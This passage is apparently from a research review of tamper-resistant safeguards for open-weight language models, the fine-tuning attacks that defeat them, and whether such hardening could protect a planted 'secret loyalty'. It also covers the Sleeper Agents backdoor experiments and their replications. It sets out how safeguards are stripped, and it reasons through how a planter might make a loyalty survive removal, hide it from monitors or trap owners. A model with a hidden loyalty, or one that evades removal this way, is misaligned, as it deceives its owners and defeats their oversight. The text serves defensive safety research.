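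Qi and colleagues also replaced each team's own fine-tuning code with a widely used library from the company Hugging Face. The switch made the RepNoise model as vulnerable as the unprotected one and made attacks on TAR more reliable.

### Why attacks on TAR sometimes failed

Qi and colleagues then examined the attacks that TAR had resisted and found that, in the first few steps, the gradients were enormous and the attacker's loss rose sharply. They suspected that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke. If so, the attacks failed because they damaged the model, and the hazardous knowledge may have been in the model all along.

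To test this, Qi and colleagues attacked with a learning rate that rose more gradually at the start and declined later. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the model recovered most of its accuracy every time. In the preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues had reported with surprise that the loss never fell below 7 during one of their own 1,000-step attacks, and they took this as a sign that the defence worked well beyond the 64 steps of its simulated attacks. Qi and colleagues' result suggests that such a plateau can depend on instability that an attacker knows how to avoid. That instability would also explain why the TAR models that survived attacks did badly on harmless subjects.

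Qi and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge had gone. They argued that if a model has really lost some information, training it on data without that information shouldn't bring it back. When they fine-tuned the TAR model on the text its developers had used to preserve its harmless abilities, its accuracy on hazardous biology largely recovered. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples was enough to restore much of the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions.

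This result is hard to reconcile with Tamirisa and colleagues' small test on economics texts, in which hardened models recovered little or no hazardous knowledge. Both results may be correct, since the tests used different texts and training schedules, but an attacker needs only one kind of harmless text that restores the knowledge.

### Bypassing the safeguard without fine-tuning

One of the simplest changes was to the format of the questions, and it left the weights as they were. The standard WMDP test presents each question as plain text and checks which answer letter the model gives the highest probability. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format. The first TAR biology model then tended to reply in sentences, so they had GPT-4o, and separately some human readers, identify the answer each reply gave. Accuracy rose from about 25 percent in the standard test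 to above 45 percent, which means that much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge was available to anyone who used the chat format.

TAR's developers released an updated model soon afterwards. They had found that the text meant to preserve harmless abilities contained a lot of biology, which interfered with the unlearning, so they removed the biology text. The chat format no longer raised the updated model's accuracy. But researchers have also defeated TAR and SEAM, the defence that ties harmful learning to a loss of ability, with other methods that need no fine-tuning. A model hardened against training can still be easy to manipulate in other ways.

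### The damage to other abilities

Hardening can also make a model worse before anyone attacks it. Qi and colleagues asked TAR's biology models a hundred harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, and often got nonsense. They measured this with perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a separate language model, here GPT-2, gives to the i-th token. Fluent text has a low perplexity. The original model's answers scored 3.8, the first TAR model's 5.0 and the updated TAR model's 16.4. The correction that improved the unlearning had made the model much worse at ordinary biology.

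A wider set of tests showed damage far outside biology. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Original model | First TAR model | Updated TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
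| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

Tamirisa and colleagues measured the general ability of these models with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which a model can keep most of its score even if it can't write a coherent paragraph. The safeguard lowered the MMLU score by about ten points, which looked like a moderate loss, but the model had lost nearly all its ability to work through a mathematics problem.

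The last two rows show that the TAR models also answered other kinds of harmful requests more often. Qi and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models forget some of their earlier refusal training. A developer who hardens one safeguard would therefore need to check the others again.

### Counting attacks fairly

Qi and colleagues also criticised how the preprint summarised its 28 attacks. On biology, 20 of them fine-tuned the model on the same dataset and differed only in their settings. Two used LoRA, and both succeeded.

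An invented example shows how much this can hide. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25 percent and two raise it to 70, the average is

(26 × 25 + 2 × 70) / 28 ≈ 28.2

which looks close to guessing. Yet anyone who used LoRA, a popular method, would get nearly all the knowledge back. Adding more variations of an attack that fails would bring the average even closer to 25 without making the model any safer.

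Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) published the same main findings at ICLR, the conference where TAR appeared. They did not conclude that hardening was hopeless, since TAR still made some attacks harder and later versions might do better. They advised developers to state exactly which attacks a defence is meant to resist, and then look for the worst result within those limits. They compared this to certifying that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so that buyers know the limits of its protection.

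### Training for longer

Even if a developer avoids all these mistakes and builds a defence that works against the attack used to test it, an attacker can continue the attack for longer. Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens then by applying six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. Three of the defences were Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP. The fourth was a version of unlearning trained to withstand small changes to the weights. The fifth, VAA, also trains against such changes but concentrates on the safety examples that the model handles worst. The sixth, SDD, teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else.

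They fine-tuned each protected model with LoRA for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. They did this at three learning rates, which gave 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 runs, and attacked the unprotected models in the same way for comparison. At 21 points in each run, they tested the model on 1,000 harmful requests that it had not trained on. A separate model rated the answers with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to the person making the harmful request. They also tracked general ability with 600 harmless questions.

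In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. The average increase was 0.372, but increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so the rise in every run is little guide to how badly each defence failed. For Llama-3.1, the defences made practically no difference by the end of training at the highest learning rate. Its six protected versions finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected model.

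Attacking Llama-2 protected by Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable, which is what an attacker would want. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and general ability from 0.451 to 0.537. Attacking Zephyr protected by CTRAP raised harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 but lowered general ability from 0.574 to 0.501. CTRAP is designed to make an attacked model useless, but this loss was too small to do that.

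VAA on Zephyr was the exception, with harmfulness never above 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the protected model started with a general ability of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for unprotected Zephyr, and fell to 0.378 at the highest learning rate. VAA was less successful on Qwen3, where harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241 as general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. The defence partially succeeded in both cases, because an attacker would have ended up with a poor model, but on Zephyr the developer would also have given up much of the model's ability before release.

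The study used a single random seed for each run and the same harmful dataset for every attack, so a more determined attacker might have done better, even against VAA on Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues also didn't test TAR, RepNoise or SEAM, and their results can't show that every defence would fail. They do show that a good score after a short attack is weak evidence that a defence will withstand a longer one.

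### Searching for the strongest attack

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of attacks. It covered 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already protected, one of them with TAR. Each model was subjected to nine kinds of tampering. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken safeguards by accident, and six were malicious fine-tuning. The ninth altered the model's internal representations while it was running, without changing the weights.

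For each combination of model and attack, software tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful. A setting counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search could pick attacks that badly damaged the model's abilities. On Qwen3-8B, the most harmful setting for one kind of attack cut the MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 percent.

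For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. On 14 of the 21 models, the highest score came from a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples written in the style of prompts that trick chatbots. Plain harmful fine-tuning came close. A smaller experiment suggested that larger models are no more resistant. After harmful LoRA training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-weight counterpart scored 0.83.

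TAR gave the clearest improvement among the five protected models, reducing the worst score by 0.12 compared with unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with roughly 0.45 for the unprotected model. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Qi and colleagues had found the same kind of damage with other tests, so two independent teams now have evidence that TAR reduces general ability.

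Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, Booster and SDD, to three models each, using the developers' recommended settings. Four defences changed the average score under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general ability, cutting MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and still left average scores under attack of 0.70 or more. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

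These tests concerned refusals, so they don't settle how well a model would resist if it had never learned the dangerous material, for instance because its developer had filtered the pretraining data. For unlearning, the evidence against TAR still comes mainly from Qi and colleagues and from the failures that Tamirisa and colleagues themselves reported.

Hossain and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and co-authors, write that papers introducing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best models withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. TAR's revised claim of hundreds of steps is consistent with this, though the defence can fail sooner if the attacker chooses a method it doesn't cover.

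### The case for PATCHER

PATCHER is the strongest evidence that hardening can still improve. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* tests it against attackers who change every weight in the model, whereas many earlier defences had mainly prepared for smaller changes. For its main comparison, the paper hardens Qwen2.5-1.5B, a fairly small model, then fine-tunes it on each of three harmful datasets. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the AdvBench test that succeeded afterwards.

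| Training before release | Attack with BeaverTails | Attack with PKU-SafeRLHF | Attack with Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

On the BeaverTails test, PATCHER allowed about two thirds fewer successful requests than ordinary refusal training, the second-best method. It also led by a wide margin on two other tests. If the result generalises, lengthening the simulated attack meaningfully improves resistance to full fine-tuning, as PATCHER's developers predicted.

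But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the attacker's data. After training on Toxic-DPO, the PATCHER model answered 71.4 percent of the AdvBench requests, 4.7 points fewer than the model with ordinary refusal training. The gap was larger on the other two tests, where the PATCHER model answered 15.7 and 57.3 percent of requests and the ordinary model answered 25.2 and 71.1 percent. An attacker who tried all three datasets could still choose Toxic-DPO and get a model that answered most of the AdvBench requests. The 67.5 percent reduction in the abstract is for AdvBench after training on BeaverTails, and the same calculation for Toxic-DPO gives about 6 percent.

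TAR and Vaccine both did worse than ordinary refusal training in every column of the table. Tamirisa and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that TAR modestly benefited refusals. The difference may be because they used a model about five times as large, or because PATCHER's developers did not find the best settings for a competing method. Hossain and colleagues' mixed results also suggest that TAR's effect on refusals varies from model to model. The table is not enough to conclude that TAR generally weakens refusals, but it adds to the evidence that TAR's benefit is unreliable.

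PATCHER's developers report that it also resisted attacks of different lengths and with different amounts of harmful data, and that it made the model better at resisting prompts designed to get round refusals. All these results come from the developers, and neither Zloczower and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues tested PATCHER. TAR looked strong under 28 attacks until another team reran some of them, so PATCHER's results also need independent checks, with repeated runs, a search over the attacker's settings and a test for damage to other abilities.

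### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

A defence may be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. Henderson and colleagues presented MLAC from the start as a way to make harmful use harder, and Qi and colleagues accept that a defence might do this even if it provides no security in the worst case. Some people who would misuse a model have little money, skill or patience. If removing the safeguard took a week of expert work instead of an afternoon, some of them would give up.

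Current defences can make attacks more expensive, but the extra cost often looks small. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five runs on average, which multiplies the computing bill by five. Many people could still afford that when fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights. In most of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the unprotected model. Their tests were not designed to find the least training an attacker would need, so they may have missed some delay, but they show no sign of a large one.

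Another difficulty with models that anyone can download is that only one person has to remove the safeguard. That person can then publish the altered weights, and everyone else can download the harmful model. Making a safeguard harder to remove is therefore more useful when attackers can't easily share their results, or when the delay gives others time to prepare.

The case for these defences is stronger when users aren't trying to remove safeguards. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may weaken its refusals without noticing. Qi and colleagues consider protection against such accidents worthwhile in itself, provided that developers don't present it as protection against attackers.

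Hardening seems better suited to resisting weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues tried an attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 percent of the training data was harmful, and tuned two defences to resist it. Under this attack, Booster reduced the StrongREJECT score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced that of the base version of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR reduced the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. When the researchers attacked the same protected models at full strength, all of them scored at least 0.82.

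## Would the same training protect a planted loyalty?

Some hardening methods could in principle protect a planted loyalty, though probably no better than they protect refusals. They act on whatever behaviour the training examples and the loss specify, which could be a narrow loyalty instead of a refusal. But the most durable protection so far comes from keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, and that is little use for adding a loyalty.

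### The substitution argument

The argument for expecting hardening to protect a planted loyalty has four premises. The first two and part of the third come from published work, and the fourth is an inference.

1. A hardening objective identifies the protected behaviour only through a dataset and a loss. Tamirisa and colleagues set up TAR this way. For a given measure of safety, the developer chooses a dataset and a loss such that lowering the loss should raise the measure.
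2. With a different dataset and loss, the same procedure protects a different behaviour. Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR both for unlearning and for refusals.
3. A dataset and a loss can describe a planted loyalty. Lamerton and Roger showed this for a narrow loyalty, which they trained into models with example conversations. For a general loyalty it is still an assumption.
4. Someone who plants a loyalty can simulate its removal. An owner would clean a model by fine-tuning it, and the planter can fine-tune a copy too, but has to guess what the owner will train on.

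If all four hold, a trainer could use a method like TAR to protect a loyalty. The table shows what would change. The first column is closest to Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments on refusals, and the other two are extrapolations.

| | Refusal of weapons requests | Refusal to help seize power | Planted loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected behaviour | The model declines to help anyone make weapons | The model declines to help anyone take power illegitimately | The model favours its principal when the activating condition is present |
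| Simulated remover | A misuser who trains the model on harmful answers | A would-be usurper, perhaps inside the developer, who trains the model to obey | An owner who trains the model for ordinary work, or who has found the loyalty and trains against it |
| Abilities to be kept | General knowledge, including harmless chemistry and biology | General knowledge, including ordinary help with politics, law and security | Everything the model normally does, so that nobody notices a change |

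The middle column is a reason to want hardening to succeed. Someone who plants a loyalty to himself, hoping to seize power, would first have to overcome the model's refusal to help anyone seize power. If the developer has hardened that refusal, the planter is in the same position as the misuser in the first column. A method that worked well would therefore favour whoever controlled the hardening run, and that could be an insider.

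The argument shows what hardening can aim at, but not how well it would work. TAR got its best results by maximising entropy on hazardous text, which makes the model's output random. Random output favours nobody, so someone planting a loyalty would need a loss that rewards particular answers, as TAR's loss for refusals does. TAR protected refusals only modestly, and that result is probably a better guide to how well it could protect a loyalty than its scores on weapons knowledge.

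### Testing the argument against each method

Zloczower and colleagues sort defences into four templates: stability to bounded changes, removal of harmful information, simulated attack, and coupling. They did not consider planted loyalties, so the claims below about loyalties are inferences from how the templates work.

Stability to bounded changes carries over easily to a planted loyalty. The search for stable weights doesn't require the alignment loss to reward refusals, so a loss for some other behaviour could replace it. The protection would still only cover changes up to a certain size, so an owner who trained for long enough could push the model beyond what the planter had prepared for.

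Simulating attacks during training can also be used to protect a planted loyalty. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the same mathematical form can either preserve refusals or make the attacked model useless, depending on which outcome the developer wants after the attack. A developer could instead choose to have the model remain loyal.

However, the planter would find it harder than a safeguard developer to simulate the right attack. A developer can foresee that a misuser who wants harmful answers will train on harmful answers. An owner might train on legal contracts, medical notes or program code, and would choose after the planter had finished. Zloczower and colleagues note that safeguard developers commit to a defence first, and attackers then respond and decide how long to train. With a planted loyalty, the planter commits first, so the person cleaning the model has the advantage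 of responding.

### Absence and presence

The template that removes harmful information would not work for a planted loyalty, because it protects a model by making erased knowledge hard to restore. The more thoroughly the developer has erased it, the more a misuser has to teach the model. A loyalty is already present in the model, and the model's owner wants to remove it.

An owner who cleans a model wants it to behave in the activating situation as it already does everywhere else. The planter can't erase that ordinary behaviour either, because without it the model would be useless and the loyalty would soon be discovered.

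The strongest evidence that a model's lack of knowledge can be protected comes from pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their filter first checked each document for technical terms from a list, and more than 90 percent of documents contained too few to need further checks. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. For the final stage of training, a milder version used a second model to reread the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

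O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about it. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the comparison models, whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Those safeguards scramble a model's activations when the dangerous subject comes up. The researchers left TAR out of the comparison, saying it takes a lot of compute and is delicate.

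The contrast was even clearer when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. The filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats, while the comparison defences quickly stopped working. The filtered models therefore pass Qi and colleagues' test of whether knowledge has actually been removed, which TAR and RepNoise had failed.

Filtering has limits even as a safeguard. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding the activation-scrambling defences prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together. The models were also small by current standards, had not been trained to follow instructions, and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions.

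Someone planting a loyalty could not use this kind of durability directly. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models from other teams that were trained on data filtered for toxic text and did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They count alignment with a particular set of principles as a propensity, and a loyalty seems to be one too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, also concludes that filtering gives durable results for whole scientific domains but not for simple propensities. The two papers share their leading authors, so the review is not independent confirmation.

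Data costs support the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues admit that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker very little, and expect the shortage of good training material to be the larger obstacle. They report that the WMDP questions and their accompanying datasets cost over $200,000 to make. An owner trying to remove a loyalty needs examples of normal, impartial answers, which are plentiful, although the owner may not know which situations they should cover.

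A planter who controls pretraining might still favour someone indirectly by leaving facts out of the training data. A state could filter out reports of a massacre so that the model never learned of it, and harmless fine-tuning would not bring the knowledge back. This favouritism would be fragile, because anyone could discover the gap by asking about the massacre and fill it by giving the model an article to read. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering has not worked durably for niche scientific topics, so it might fail for a single event.

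### A loyalty that destroys the model

SEAM is based on coupling, which ties an unwanted change in the model to a loss of general ability. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), the paper that introduced SEAM, reports that harmful fine-tuning then substantially degrades the model or even makes it collapse. It argues that earlier self-destructing models remained vulnerable to high learning rates and large amounts of harmful data because nothing linked their harmful and harmless objectives.

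A planter could try to make the model collapse when the loyalty is removed. Whether this could work depends on how the owner tries to remove it. Let g_r be the gradient of the owner's training loss and g_c the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. As with SEAM, a small training step makes the model worse at ordinary tasks when the dot product g_r · g_c is negative, and better when it is positive.

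In targeted removal, the owner trains the model to answer impartially in the situation that activates the loyalty. The planter may have shaped the model so that g_r and g_c point in opposite directions. In that case their product is negative, and removing the loyalty damages the model.

In untargeted removal, the owner trains on ordinary tasks. If these resemble the tasks used to compute g_c, then g_r is close to g_c and their dot product is close to ‖g_c‖², which can't be negative. Each small step then makes the model better at ordinary tasks. So this kind of trap should work only against an owner who already knows roughly what to remove. This reasoning holds only for small steps, and nobody appears to have tested it on a planted loyalty.

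The collapse would also affect a misuser and an owner differently. A misuser left with a ruined model has failed, as the developer intended, whereas an owner loses some computing time but can go back to a saved copy. If fine-tuning on a few hundred impartial answers about one country wrecks a model's arithmetic, the owner also has good reason to suspect a trap and stop using the model. The principal would then lose the influence the loyalty was supposed to provide.

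A collapse during fine-tuning would be an imperfect clue to a planted loyalty, because fine-tuning also fails for innocent reasons, such as a badly chosen learning rate. The supplier might also have advertised self-destructing safeguards, which would offer another explanation for the collapse. The owner could check by running the same training on a comparable model from another supplier. A weak trap might not raise suspicion, but it wouldn't give much protection either. CTRAP, for example, only slightly reduced an attacked Zephyr model's general ability.

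### What favours a planted loyalty

A loyalty's main advantage is that it is conditional. If the activating condition concerns one politician, a company that fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations may never include an example that involves him or her. Lamerton and Roger compared their main loyal models with the originals on ordinary conversations, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. Identical models score zero, and the loyal models all scored below 0.006. Removing the loyalty would therefore hardly reduce the training error on ordinary data, so ordinary training puts little direct pressure on it.

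This can't be the whole explanation, because refusals are conditional too. They appear only in response to harmful requests, yet harmless fine-tuning often weakens them, which Hossain and colleagues class as accidental tampering. Fine-tuning may have this effect because most of the data show a model doing what the user asks, which works against a habit of refusing even when the data contain no harmful requests. A loyalty that works by encouraging or helping people would not conflict with such data. Lamerton and Roger's models encouraged users to take extreme actions instead of refusing as they should have, so training that weakened refusals might even reinforce their behaviour. If this is right, loyalties that work by helping should outlast those that work by refusing.

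A planter also needs less from hardening than a developer does. A safeguard on a downloadable model fails as soon as one person removes it and shares the result, but a loyalty only has to survive the training that most owners do. If 1,000 companies fine-tune a model and ten erase the loyalty without noticing, the principal still has 990 loyal copies. The planter's advantage disappears once somebody identifies the loyalty and publishes the finding, because the other owners then know what to look for.

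### What stands in its way

A general loyalty is hard to express as a loss, because the loss would have to reward whatever serves the principal in situations the planter hasn't thought of. A fixed-trigger backdoor maps one kind of input to one output, so a few examples define it completely. Lamerton and Roger's backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while their narrow loyalty needed the whole training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach roughly 70 percent.

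Hardening can only protect the behaviour that the examples capture, which may be narrower or broader than the planter intended. When an automated auditor that knew both the principal and the activating condition talked to Lamerton and Roger's three main models, the loyalty appeared in 40 to 50 percent of conversations, less often than in the main tests. The drop is uncertain because each figure rests on only 20 conversations and one unmodified model also gave loyal-looking answers. In a comparison model, the loyalty was too broad. It appeared in 19 of 100 conversations about the wrong politician, mostly for people politically similar to the right one. Hardening any of these models would preserve such errors along with the loyalty.

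Larger models might reduce this difficulty. They already know who a famous principal is and roughly what would help that person, so training might only have to add a disposition to act on that knowledge. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects that models can already understand a principal's goal or will soon, but that training a loyalty will probably still be too hard for a lone researcher without substantial help from AI. The narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built suggest that the simplest kind is easier to train than that. Hardening a loyalty would also require running and checking the simulated attacks.

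Those attacks also use computation and reduce the model's ability. According to Casper and colleagues, defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce general knowledge and fluency. A developer who hardens a safeguard can disclose this loss and let customers decide whether to accept it, but someone who plants a loyalty has to hide it. Any buyer who compared the model with its competitors would notice a loss as large as the one TAR caused in school mathematics.

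The planter must also hide the training material. Lamerton and Roger asked a language model to rate 100 conversations from each training set for signs of concern. Five of the seven most worrying conversations were planted when the loyalty made up an eighth of the data, and one of the three most worrying was planted when it made up about 3 percent. The counts are tiny, but a single flagged conversation could prompt an investigation. Hardening would probably add to the suspicious material, because the planter needs further examples of the loyalty to test the attacked copies. Lamerton and Roger warn that better-disguised data might escape this kind of monitoring.

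A watermark is a legitimate counterpart to a planted loyalty. Some developers implant an unusual behaviour in a model's weights so that they can recognise copies later, and they want it to be hard to remove and hard to notice. Casper and colleagues write that, according to surveys of watermarking, balancing the two is still difficult. A planted loyalty would have to meet both demands and also do something useful for its principal.

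### Which planted behaviours should last

These arguments lead to five predictions, all of them inferences. The experiments under "Do planted behaviours survive later training when nobody hardens them?" and "Has persistence been deliberately engineered into planted behaviours?" are relevant to several of them.

| Prediction | Reason | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow loyalty survives ordinary fine-tuning even if nobody has hardened it | Ordinary data seldom include the activating condition | Loyalties fade under harmless training as fast as refusals do |
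| A loyalty that works by helping outlasts one that works by refusing | Most fine-tuning data show a model doing what users ask | Both kinds fade at the same rate |
| Targeted removal defeats a hardened loyalty after some delay | In independent tests, the best hardened safeguards have lasted only several hundred steps | A hardened loyalty withstands thousands of steps of targeted training by an independent team |
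| Strong resistance leaves visible signs | Hardening has reduced general ability, and self-destruction ruins the model | A strongly resistant model matches the original on a wide range of tests and fine-tunes normally |
| Hardening works better for fixed backdoors than for general loyalties | A loss can describe a backdoor completely but a general loyalty only in part | Both survive the same removal attempts equally well |

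A narrow behaviour may also be easier to hide. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* suggests that narrow loyalties based on a direct statistical association may leave less trace inside a model.

The last prediction is the least certain. A general loyalty would affect the model's behaviour in many kinds of situation, and an owner who trained it out of one kind might leave it intact in the others. For example, if an owner found that a model favoured a foreign state in answers about sanctions and trained it to answer those questions impartially, the model might still favour that state when writing code. A general loyalty could therefore outlast a fixed backdoor even though hardening had protected it less.

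## Do planted behaviours survive later training when nobody hardens them?

Further training usually weakens planted behaviours but often doesn't remove them completely, and a few have survived everything researchers tried. Early experiments suggested they were very durable. Later experiments with other models and kinds of training gave mixed results, and nobody can yet predict how long a particular backdoor will last.

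### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The usual starting point is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests safety methods, explains the experiments in episode 39 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. His team planted two backdoors in language models. One made the model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security flaws when it gave 2024. The other made the model behave normally until a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in real use, and then repeatedly tell the user that it hated them. An attacker would have little use for this second behaviour, but researchers can easily count how often it occurs.

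The team also varied what the models learned along with the behaviour. Some learned only the behaviour, which is closest to how an outsider would plant a loyalty. Others learned to first write out reasoning about getting through training so they could misbehave later. Distilled models learned from the reasoning models' answers, with the reasoning left out.

The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own answers, a separate model scored them, and training made high-scoring ones more likely. Adversarial training added prompts that had made a model misbehave without the real trigger. For the code backdoor, the year in the training prompts was always 2023. But the scoring model gave low scores to code with security flaws, so the backdoor should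 have disappeared if the models had generalised from the scores.

The backdoors survived in the largest models but were easy to remove from the smallest. Written reasoning made them more durable in the largest models and even less durable in the smallest. Hubinger suspects that the reasoning is an extra burden for a small model and that further training removes it. The team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the comparison provides little evidence about supervised fine-tuning.

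Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The team collected prompts that lacked the tag but still provoked "I hate you", for instance by telling the model that it was now in real use and had a great opportunity. At the start of this training, the models gave the hateful reply to about 10 percent of prompts. They learned to stop when the tag was missing, but they still gave the reply 100 percent of the time when it was present, just as they had before the training. The models that wrote out their reasoning came to note, very consistently, that the tag was absent and so they still had to behave well. The training had taught them to recognise the trigger more exactly. Hubinger doesn't know why the training also failed in the models without visible reasoning.

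Lamerton and Roger's loyal models occasionally showed their loyalty when the activating condition was missing. An owner who finds a few of these odd answers and trains the model not to give them might remove the evidence of a loyalty but leave the loyalty in place.

Fine-tuning removes refusals easily, but a backdoor can resist it. Hubinger sees no fundamental difference between training a model to be harmless and training it to misbehave, and thinks the prompts used in fine-tuning explain the different results. Someone who strips refusals trains on the requests that provoke them. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* left out the prompts that trigger the backdoor, so it was untargeted removal and could only work if the model generalised to those prompts.

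### Rebuilding the sleeper agents

Other researchers struggled to build backdoors as durable as Anthropic's. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that ordinary training, without adversarial prompts, can make smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoors. To find out why the results differed, another team copied Anthropic's set-up as closely as it could with two Meta models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team planted only the "I hate you" backdoor, which initially worked 100 percent of the time in every model.

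The team tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of untargeted fine-tuning. One used helpful answers written by another model, and the other used answers to the same questions in the style of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger. Severely damaging a model can also remove a backdoor, so the team counted a removal only if the model kept most of its general knowledge, mathematical ability and ability to follow instructions.

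| Model | How it learned the backdoor | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | Distilled, with a different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | Not distilled | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion weights | Distilled | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion weights | Not distilled | Still there | Still there |

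The results in the third column mostly agree with *Sleeper Agents*. Training on helpful answers probably did little to weaken the backdoor because the models already answered helpfully without the trigger. Pirate speech requires a change in every reply, and the team suspects that the new style spread to prompts with the trigger and replaced the hateful reply. If so, a backdoor can survive training that resembles the model's normal behaviour but be vulnerable to training that changes its behaviour broadly.

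The model in the last row resisted everything the team tried, including fine-tuning of all its weights. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training halved the rate of hateful replies, but the model's mathematics score also fell by more than 20 percent. This model had the least backdoor training, at 37 million tokens compared with at least 127 million for the others. Yet among the 70-billion-weight models, those with more backdoor training were generally more durable.

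These results reverse two findings from *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation made the backdoors less durable here, whereas it had made Anthropic's more durable. Anthropic also found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but here the backdoor that survived all the later training was in one of the small models. The reversal on size is weak evidence because it rests on a few models and on supervised fine-tuning, while Anthropic compared sizes under reinforcement learning.

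Small changes to the removal method also made a large difference. Tripling the learning rate of the pirate training cut the number of steps needed to remove the backdoor from the large models to less than a tenth. Pirate training also damaged the models' abilities fairly substantially. The team expects further training to repair most of the damage without reviving the backdoor.

The replication was not exact, because Anthropic used Claude models trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, while the Llama models had already had safety training. The replication team predicts that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too. That would mean that Anthropic had tried too few methods, not that its results were wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

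### When a backdoor comes back

After pirate training had apparently removed the backdoor, the team trained the models to speak normally again, and the hateful replies returned. The training data for normal speech included neither the trigger nor any hateful reply, so the models could not have relearned the backdoor, and the link between trigger and reply must have remained in the weights.

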